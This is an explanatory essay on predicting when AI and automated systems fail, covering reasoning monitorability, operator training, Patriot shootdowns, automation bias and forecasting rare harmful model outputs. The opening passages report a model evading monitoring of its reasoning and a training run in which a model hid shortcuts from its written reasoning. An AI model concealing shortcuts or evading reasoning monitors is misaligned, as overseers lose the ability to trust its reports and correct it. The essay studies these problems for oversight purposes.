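A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task. For example, a model may have to write down the result of each flip to track which way up a coin is after a long series, and a reader can then follow the steps. A model that can answer without writing anything may still produce a plausible account that leaves out what determined the answer. Mowshowitz reports that, in tests, Argon could often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it had a motive to, but that doing so hurt its performance on hard tasks. Written reasoning may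 therefore be a better guide to long, difficult work than to a harmful act that takes little thought. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) believe that their team at Google DeepMind has helped move the field away from the general view that written reasoning is often unfaithful.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, warns of this in its subtitle, which calls such reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

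Google later produced an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and might have trusted the model with more. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it had another way to detect them, and an operator who relies on written reasoning needs one too.

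*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* gives a way to predict such damage. It sorts the rewards and penalties on the text by how they relate to the task reward. If a model needs to write something to succeed but is penalised for writing it, the two are "in conflict". In a coin-flip experiment, a penalty on length created this conflict. The model began to abbreviate, and readers could no longer be certain what it was reasoning about. Google's accident seems to be a related case, because the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

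Google therefore avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning, and has urged other companies to keep reasoning readable. Mowshowitz thinks reasoning may still be getting harder to monitor, both because of indirect pressure and because models are getting better at working things out without writing them down. OpenAI finds its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor now but warns that this may not last. A developer who depends on written reasoning should therefore check how much that reasoning leaves out each time a new model is introduced.

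Interpretability researchers try to predict behaviour from the network's internal numbers instead of from its text. One tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to recognise some condition, such as a harmful request, from those numbers. Mowshowitz lists probes among the safeguards Google runs while people use Argon. Researchers can also predict the effect of some deliberate changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how one of its models planned a rhyme. The model had represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the line that ends with it. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such work can show in advance what a model is about to write, but an operator still cannot use it to list the conditions in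 which the model will fail.

### Whether operators need explanations

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that they expect too much from it. He accepts that explanations help engineers design a system and find faults in it. But he thinks the people who deploy a system mainly need to know when it will work and when it won't, and that they can learn this without knowing why.

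Wood's main comparison is with military dogs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it for a long time can usually predict what it will do, probably better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood's dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, and Wood can tell from them whether Buddy is exploring, looking for a place to go to the toilet or about to eat something. He could describe the signs to a stranger, such as faster sniffing when Buddy knows food is nearby, but this would not help much because the stranger has never seen Buddy's normal sniffing.

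Wood also doubts that soldiers could use explanations in combat. If a weapon acts without supervision, nobody is there to read them. A list prepared beforehand of everything that might affect its decisions would be too long to use or would omit something important. A supervisor who can intervene has little time, so a full explanation may arrive too late, and a short one may leave out the detail that matters. Some explanations are also wrong or uninformative. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heat map highlighted the parts of a photograph that an AI system had used to identify a husky. A second heat map, showing the system's evidence that the same animal was a flute, looked almost identical.

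He also worries that commanders will treat having an explanation feature as enough. They may assume that anyone who can read the explanations can supervise the system, and then cut back on the long practice with one particular system that he considers essential.

The pricing experiments give Wood some support, since the people who could see the model's arithmetic were worse at correcting its largest mistake. But his argument leaves out that seeing the arithmetic can also expose mistakes. The researchers found the one-bedroom, three-bathroom case by seeing from the arithmetic that the model would overvalue bathrooms, which a long record of ordinary apartments would not have revealed. Similarly, a record of ordinary driving would not reveal that the Department of Defense's vehicle has learned to stop for a shade of red, but a good explanation could do so before the vehicle encounters a red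 awning.

Wood could reply that this is work for engineers, and it mostly is. A soldier can benefit from it without studying the network. Engineers can use explanations to look for failures in conditions nobody has tried, confirm them in trials, and give the operator a plain warning such as "may stop for red objects". This seems better than expecting operators to interpret heat maps under pressure or discover every limit for themselves.

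In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood argues that explainable software would not have prevented this, because the causes were overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and failures of teamwork. He may be right about explanations of how the software reached its outputs, but a poor interface is itself a failure of transparency, and a better display of what the airliner was doing might have helped the crew. As on Flight 447, the crew needed a clear view of the current situation more than an explanation of the software's outputs.

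The comparison with dogs is weakest where systems change. A dog changes slowly, and its handler is usually there to see it. Wood sets aside machines that keep learning during use, but even a machine that does not learn can change overnight with a software update. An operator who has used one version of an autonomous vehicle for a year cannot tell by looking at the next version which of their expectations still hold, and needs its developers to explain what they changed and what the changes are likely to affect.

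## How training and experience teach operators when a system will fail

An operator's mental model of a system usually starts with instruction. For the inspection drone, an instructor might explain what the crack detector does and describe the failures its developer knows about, such as missed cracks in low winter sun. The operator then practises on simulated cases, and later corrects the mental model in service after learning whether the detector was right.

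*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* describes a large study in which people played an online game with an AI agent. It concludes that people need to analyse how a system behaves as well as have the technology explained to them. Players who won more often estimated the agent's abilities better, although good players may simply have been better at both winning and judging the agent.

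*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) focuses on the part of the mental model that an operator uses to predict when the system will make mistakes. It calls the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong the system's *error boundary*. In the simplest version, the operator guesses where this boundary lies and uses that guess as a rule for which cases to trust and which to check. The rule can be too broad or too narrow. An inspector who sees the detector miss a crack in wet concrete at dusk might stop trusting it on all wet concrete and spend hours rechecking correct answers. Another might blame something odd about that bridge, and so trust the detector when it misses a crack on the next one.

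Trust is *calibrated* when the operator relies on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. An inspector who accepts every answer from a detector that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, which is a good score, despite catching none of the detector's errors.

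People can reject good advice and accept bad advice in the same session. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI adviser in 30.5% of trials, and the adviser had been right in about two thirds of those. Richer displays made participants agree with the adviser more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

### The Patriot shootdowns

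Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (2017) is a history of the system by John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to confuse. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use that mode.

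During the 1991 Gulf War, crews facing Iraq's Scud missiles switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army came away with great confidence in the mode. In effect, it treated a short record without shootdowns as proof that the mode was reliable. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on such warnings and went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

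During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) reports that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice and that their displays were confusing and sometimes wrong.

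Commanders now wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Some time later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But because the units were in automatic mode, making the launchers ready allowed the system to fire, and the first available launcher did. Its missile searched for the target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit a US Navy F-18. Hawley thinks that the tactical director either did not know which mode the units were in or forgot it under pressure.

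Hawley counts these as two of only 11 engagements. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the second shot. Hawley calls this hindsight, because both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Before the war, the Army held that crews should trust the system without question. It certified them largely on whether they could carry out set procedures, and the board itself criticised this training for stressing "rote drills" over critical thinking. Drills with one correct response teach a crew to give that response quickly, without practice in asking whether the object on the screen is real. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

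After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put cases like the two shootdowns into its training, and taught crews how to query the system about its identification of a target. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was still not much longer and that crews still left their posts before becoming really proficient. In operational tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially in unexpected situations crews had neither seen nor trained for.

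Hawley had predicted the trouble, so he is not a neutral witness. Poor training was also only one of several causes, and a well-trained crew with ten seconds to decide and a wrong classification on the screen might also have fired at the Tornado. The errors in later tests are better evidence about training, because by then crews knew the system was fallible and had practised on the known failures, but still made mistakes in unfamiliar cases.

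### What makes training realistic

Hawley wants trainees to work through "tough cases" that stretch their skill and their understanding of the system. For the drone, such an exercise would give inspectors photographs in which the detector has marked some shadows as cracks and missed some real cracks, without telling them which. This would be harder than a rote exercise in which they confirm the cracks the detector has marked. A few photographs should be too unclear for anyone to judge, so that the right response is to send the drone back for another look.

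Trainees can practise doubting a system only if it is sometimes wrong during the exercise and they can check it. But instructors can include too many errors. If the detector is wrong in half of the training photographs, inspectors may learn to overrule a system that is right 99 times in 100 in service. Hawley similarly warns that Patriot operators who distrust the automation and hold it back may be overwhelmed when many missiles attack at once. Instructors could correct for this by following the hard cases with a long session in which errors are as rare as they are in service.

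Expertise, as Hawley uses the term, also takes long hands-on practice, which the Army cuts short by routinely moving people between jobs. Puscas recommends longer training and regular updates to it. She also wants operators to learn where a system is most vulnerable and how it changes from one environment to another. Instructors also have to watch for habits that operators carry over from an older system.

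Some human limits remain even after good training. A general whose question prompted Hawley's investigation described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Some people keep watch better than others, but Puscas reports that error rates rise with time spent on repetitive or supervisory tasks, even among people who have been selected and trained.

A more basic limit is that instructors can simulate only the failures they have imagined. The Army could simulate the Patriot failures of 2003 once they had happened, but nobody could have trained F-22 pilots for a loss of navigation at the date line without already suspecting a problem there. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), and argued that training should therefore teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge also thought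 it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to supply intelligence, a description that largely fits the Patriot crews.

A general strategy might be to compare two independent readings and move to a safe state when they disagree. Instructors could have drone operators practise this with invented faults, such as a height reading that contradicts the camera. This might help operators cope with an unfamiliar failure, though they still would not know where to expect it.

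Training operators is even harder when the system keeps learning in service. Puscas points out that such a system will learn different things in training and in the operational environment, so operators have no fixed behaviour to practise with.

### What experience can reveal

Experience can teach operators about failures that nobody imagined, but how much they learn depends on how often the system fails. If each use has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, an operator has about a 61% chance (0.999<sup>500</sup>) of seeing no failures in 500 uses.

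| Failure rate | Chance of meeting a failure in 500 uses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

An inspector who flies a drone once every working day will make 500 flights in about two years, but will need about 12 years to have a 95% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 1,000 flights. Experience therefore teaches operators about common failures fairly quickly but very little about rare ones.

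Seeing one failure also may not be enough to teach an operator the pattern behind it. If a drone fails once in 1,000 flights on average, an inspector who makes 500 flights has only a 9% chance of seeing two or more failures. Suppose 200 inspectors each make 500 flights. Together they will see about 100 failures, which could be enough for an engineer to find a pattern, but about 121 of the inspectors will have seen none. An operator can therefore learn much more from other people's incident reports than from personal experience, as long as somebody collects them.

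These figures assume that operators find out about every failure. An inspector knows at once when a drone hits a wall, but may never learn that the detector missed a crack. If only one failure in five is discovered, the 39% chance drops to under 10%.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model that was secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. In the first experiment, with 123 students, everyone learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of students whose model had always been right adopted its answer, as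 did 61% of those whose model had been wrong all four times.

That 61% is partly a product of the design, because the student had been unsure about the fifth question, and about 40% would have switched by chance. The comparison with students who got no feedback is more informative. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who got feedback followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, people followed helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, so they had learned nothing useful about which to trust. Five short conversations are not much experience, and few real assistants are instructed to mislead. But people often ask an AI model about things they cannot check, and more conversations of that kind would not necessarily teach them more about when to trust it.

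### Complacency and automation surprises

Months of use without a visible failure also change how people work. Some growth in trust is reasonable, since 500 clean flights do support a failure rate below about 0.6%. But checks are still needed, because their purpose is to catch the rare failure. Hawley describes how a long successful run usually makes operators complacent, so they skip checks they would once have made. They also lose practice at doing the task by hand, which makes them slower to notice a problem and take over. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may for this reason need the greatest investment in training.

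*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that gives an idea of how strongly trusted advice can affect radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

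| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Long experience reading mammograms helped, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of these cases right. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from that order and how much from seeing any suggestion at all. Real products may also make errors that are easier or harder to spot than those in the experiment.

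Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots, used the term *automation surprise* for when an automated system does something its crew did not expect. Often the crew has lost track of which mode the system is in. This happened with the order that led to the loss of the F-18. The launch was correct for the system's mode, but it astonished the person who had given the order. Hawley advises users of any newly automated system to expect such surprises and to allow time to find out what the system can actually do. He would also like units to be as constantly wary as aircraft-carrier deck crews, though he admits that this is hard to keep up.

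### Which errors people can learn to predict

Even with plenty of failures and immediate feedback, people learn some error patterns much more easily than others. Bansal and colleagues investigated this with an online game set on an assembly line, in which players decided whether each object was defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. Players could see features such as colour, shape and size, but the correct answers seemed random to them, so they could not learn the task itself, only when Marvin was wrong.

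Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. If Marvin's advice is right 80% of the time, accepting all of it earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Players could therefore make money only by working out which objects Marvin was likely to get wrong.

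One player's record shows how this happened. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. The player then lost money on small blue circles and added a separate rule for them. After one more mistake with a small red circle, the player apparently realised that colour was irrelevant, and made almost no errors from about round 45.

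Players did better when a single combination of features described all the errors ("red and square") than when there were two ("red and square, or small and circle"). They generally did worse as the number of visible features increased, even if the extra features were unrelated to the errors. Randomness in the errors reduced performance most. In one version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never on the others, and players still learned to make the best choice. When Marvin was also wrong on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, players made the best choice only about half the time and barely improved with practice.

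Part of the reason may be that players had less to gain. Outside the pattern, accepting advice that is right 85% of the time earns only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it is always right. A player who sensibly trusted Marvin there would still sometimes lose 16 cents, and might take the loss as a sign that the rule was wrong.

The researchers hired only 25 people for each version of the game and dropped the worst-scoring quarter to remove careless players. The game was also much simpler than real work, so the published results, if anything, overstate how well the average person would do. They are discouraging for learned systems, because the errors of these systems often resemble the pattern that players could not learn. Bansal and colleagues explain that errors can look random to an operator when the system responds to features the operator cannot see. The crack detector that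 misses 3% of cracks on wet concrete at dusk may be responding to some regular arrangement of pixels, but an inspector sees only an occasional, unexplained miss.

They therefore recommend that developers choose between models partly by how easily people can learn each model's errors. A slightly less accurate detector that fails only on wet concrete could be the better choice, because inspectors would know when to check its results.

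### When an update spoils the mental model

What an operator has learned about a system's failures can also become wrong when the system is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor will now accept wrong predictions about some elderly patients.

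They measure the problem with a *compatibility score*:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose that the old version of Marvin is right on 80 objects in 100 and that a player knows which ones. The player accepts those 80 and earns 320 cents. An update makes Marvin right on 85, but these include only 68 of the original 80, so *C* is 0.85. If the player keeps to the old rule, the next 100 objects bring 68 × 4 − 12 × 16 = 80 cents, three quarters less than before, even though Marvin is now more accurate.

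In the experiment, players had 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. An update that only removed errors improved the players' results, but one that introduced new errors left them worse off than players who received no update, because they had to relearn the pattern of errors.

Ordinary training methods do little to prevent this. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second models all scored better but kept only 40% to 76% of the first models' correct answers. Models trained on 200 examples are unusually crude, so an update to a mature product may well lose fewer correct answers. Developers can reduce these losses by adding a penalty for new errors during training. In the study, this reduced accuracy only slightly up to a point, but very high compatibility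 with the earlier model reduced it more.

### Whether training improves reliance on AI

Several recent trials test people who have had some training in AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for one such trial with doctors in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

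*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The effect on the three flawed cases was probably larger, since the average also includes three cases without errors. Using the suggestions was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors' AI training did not make them immune to bad advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no group of untrained doctors.

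A second trial tested an addition to such training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors worked on six cases, again with errors in three of the suggestions. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). It seems that warnings about specific cases can usefully add to general training. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may be worse at catching mistakes they would make themselves.

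Knowing the subject helps people somewhat to avoid following wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutoring decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, experienced tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public recruited online were wrong 75.5% of the time. This small difference disappeared when participants saw the AI's written reasons instead of the label alone.

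Frequent use does not reliably teach operators when a system will fail. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) reports that novices tend to reject AI, that people with moderate knowledge have the best-calibrated trust, and that very frequent users may rely on it too much. The last finding is consistent with operators becoming complacent after a system has run for a long time without failures.

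Practice can still improve people's predictions. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) asked people to answer questions about speech in a foreign language. For each question, participants could accept a machine translation or ask for a professional one. With practice they got better at predicting when the machine was wrong, especially if they knew a little of the language. But they relied mainly on surface signs of error, which a fluent translation with the wrong meaning may not show.

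## How far the behaviour of language models and AI agents can be predicted

Testers have no fixed list of factors and levels to combine for a language model, because users can type any text. Suppose the bridge inspectors start using one to turn their notes into reports. One inspector might enter three tidy lines, and another might paste in 40 pages of notes in two languages with a question in the middle. Rewording a request can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same. Repeating the same request can also change it, since many developers set their models to choose partly at random among likely words.

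### What people expect a model to get right

An inspector deciding which tasks to trust a language model with will probably ask it a few questions and generalise from the answers, as they would with a new colleague. This works fairly well with people, because anyone who can do calculus can almost certainly add.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise about models. They asked each respondent how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them a model's answer to a different question, and asked for the estimate again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 standard test tasks. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. A program fitted to the survey gave a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and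 32% after a right one, so failures generally affected people's expectations more than successes.

Some of the generalisations were reasonable but wrong. People who saw the model correctly answer a problem about income and saving became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. Llama-2, a model from 2023, got that problem right but the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

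Errors like these can make a more capable model do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who works out the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will make no mistakes. The user may trust the second model with all mathematics. If a third of the questions are single-variable calculus, it will get those questions wrong.

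The researchers then scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best with 0.569 out of 1, and the lowest score was 0.466. With weights suited to someone who uses a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, but the best score was only 0.392. This suggests that GPT-4's greater ability gave such cautious users no advantage after they had seen a single answer. It is only weak evidence that better models are worse for them, because the scores are very close and depend on a program's estimates of what people would believe.

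People may also assume that a model can do whatever they find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this assumption on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). Their questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They asked each question in 15 different wordings and ranked the questions by how hard people would expect them to be.

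Models generally got fewer answers right as questions became harder for people, so the difficulty for people predicted average accuracy well. But the models were unreliable even on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions. The one exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty.

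Older models often gave no real answer to questions they could not handle, which made the failure obvious. Later models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and did not decline more often as questions got harder. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check answers often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable only on easy sums and on many anagrams, which are simple to verify. Later models were less sensitive to wording, but some wordings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones. A user who tested wordings only on hard questions could therefore choose one that made the answers to easy questions worse.

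These models are now obsolete, and none of them used tools or reasoned at length before answering. Some newer evidence supports the finding about averages. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models did better on experiments that human experts had judged easier and more feasible to predict. An expert's sense of difficulty can therefore still help decide which kinds of work to give a model, though it does not guarantee that any single answer will be correct.

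### Asking the model itself

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 small programming tasks before attempting it. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

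Researchers usually measure this second ability with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the forecaster rated a randomly chosen task that the model solved higher than a randomly chosen task that it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A forecaster can have a high AUROC and still be overconfident, since adding 20 percentage points to every estimate would leave the ranking unchanged.

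How well a model's self-assessment predicts its failures depends on what it is asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated how much effort a task needed and how able they were to do it, as well as their confidence. For most models, these additional ratings predicted failure better than confidence did, especially on hard tasks. The best rating beat confidence by about 8 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on average. In *SciPredict*, by contrast, the models' confidence did not separate right predictions from wrong ones, and human experts' ratings were a better guide. A developer relying on a model's self-assessment has to check it on the kind of work the model will do.

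*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that the models' accuracy varied greatly even between tasks built from the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject did not explain the variation. Someone who finds that a model predicts one thing well from a set of records should therefore check it again before using it to predict another from the same records. The models were usually more accurate where they gave extreme probabilities, even if those probabilities were badly off. A user could act on the predictions in those cases and send the rest to a person.

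### Forecasting success from a task's demands

A separate program, called an *assessor*, can also predict whether a model will succeed. Researchers run the model on many questions, record which it gets right, and train the assessor to predict the result from features of each question. The usual difficulty is that an assessor learns features peculiar to its training questions and predicts poorly on new kinds of question.

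Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to avoid this by describing every question with the same 18 scales. Some of them also worked on the 2024 study. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and each step up is meant to cut the number of people who could answer the question to about a tenth. Roughly one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question, and one in 1,000 a level 4 question.

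GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 published sets of test questions, or *benchmarks*. The final version of *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, in *Nature*, reports that five people who rated a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o's ratings. The researchers also estimated each model's ability on every scale as the level of demand at which it answers about half the questions correctly. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2, which is a reason a person can check.

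To make the predictions, the researchers gave an assessor the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with an assessor that used only the words in the question, and with a small language model they had trained to forecast success from the full text. The table gives the average AUROC over 15 models.

| Questions to be forecast | Demand ratings | Words alone | Trained language model |
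|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

All three assessors did well on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the one that used only words did slightly worse than guessing, but the one that used demand ratings kept much of its predictive power. It also forecast overall success rates fairly well, with an average gap between forecast and actual rates of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A user could therefore be more confident in estimating how many of a batch of new questions a model would get right than in predicting which ones.

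Assessors' scores fell more for models that reason at length. The score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Because o1 got 84% of the questions right, its assessor had fairly few failures to learn from. Better models may therefore become harder to predict unless testers keep writing harder questions.

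Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is a different measure from accuracy. Always predicting success for o1 would be 84% accurate, but it would identify none of the failures and its AUROC would be only 0.5.

Demand ratings can also help a buyer who knows only a benchmark's name, by showing what the benchmark tests. One benchmark meant to test medical calculation turned out to depend mainly on whether a model could find the relevant details in the text. But the study forecast only whether models would correctly answer text questions with gradable answers. It did not cover agents or forecast whether a model would do something harmful. The study proposes adding scales for safety.

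In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen (2026) of Google DeepMind accepts that deep learning has some dependable regularities, such as the tendency of performance to improve with more computing power. But he argues that they usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies on the Earth's surface and to the Moon's orbit. The demand ratings are an attempt to find more general regularities, and the fall from 0.84 to 0.75 gives some idea of how far that attempt has succeeded.

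### Forecasting rare outputs

A forecast of how often a model ordinarily succeeds is little help in predicting behaviour that appears once in 100,000 requests. Suppose a developer tries 900 harmful requests, the model refuses them all, and the public then makes 90,000 similar ones. By the zero-failure bound, the test result is consistent with the model complying with anywhere from none to about 300 of the public's requests.

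In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the 900 requests by estimating the probability that each will produce the harmful output, which they call its *elicitation probability*. A model that refuses a request once might comply if someone repeated it 10,000 times. In most of their experiments, they calculate the elicitation probability from the probabilities the model gives to words, which is much quicker than repeating each request thousands of times.

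Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found a pattern in how the highest probability rises. Let *p<sub>n</sub>* be the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Then for large *n*,

$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) \approx c + k \ln n$$

where *c* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In other words, each time *n* grows tenfold, the logarithm of *p<sub>n</sub>* shrinks towards zero by the same proportion. The following numbers are invented to show how this works. The power of ten goes from −6 to −4 in the test, a reduction of a third, so the forecast reduces it by a third at each further step.

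| Number of requests | Probability for the worst request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who saw only refusals in the test would learn from the forecast that the model was likely to be noticeably less safe at the scale of public use, and could fix it before release.

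The researchers tried the method on four Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. For the worst request across a range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error in that experiment was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

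A factor of ten is a useful margin for a developer who would otherwise have no estimate. But the method assumes that the test requests and the public's requests come from the same distribution, and its estimates would be less reliable if they did not. The simulated attackers in the misuse tests also did not adapt to the model's replies, whereas real attackers would. And the developer has to specify the harmful output in advance, so the method cannot estimate the probability of harms that nobody has thought to look for.

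### Time horizons

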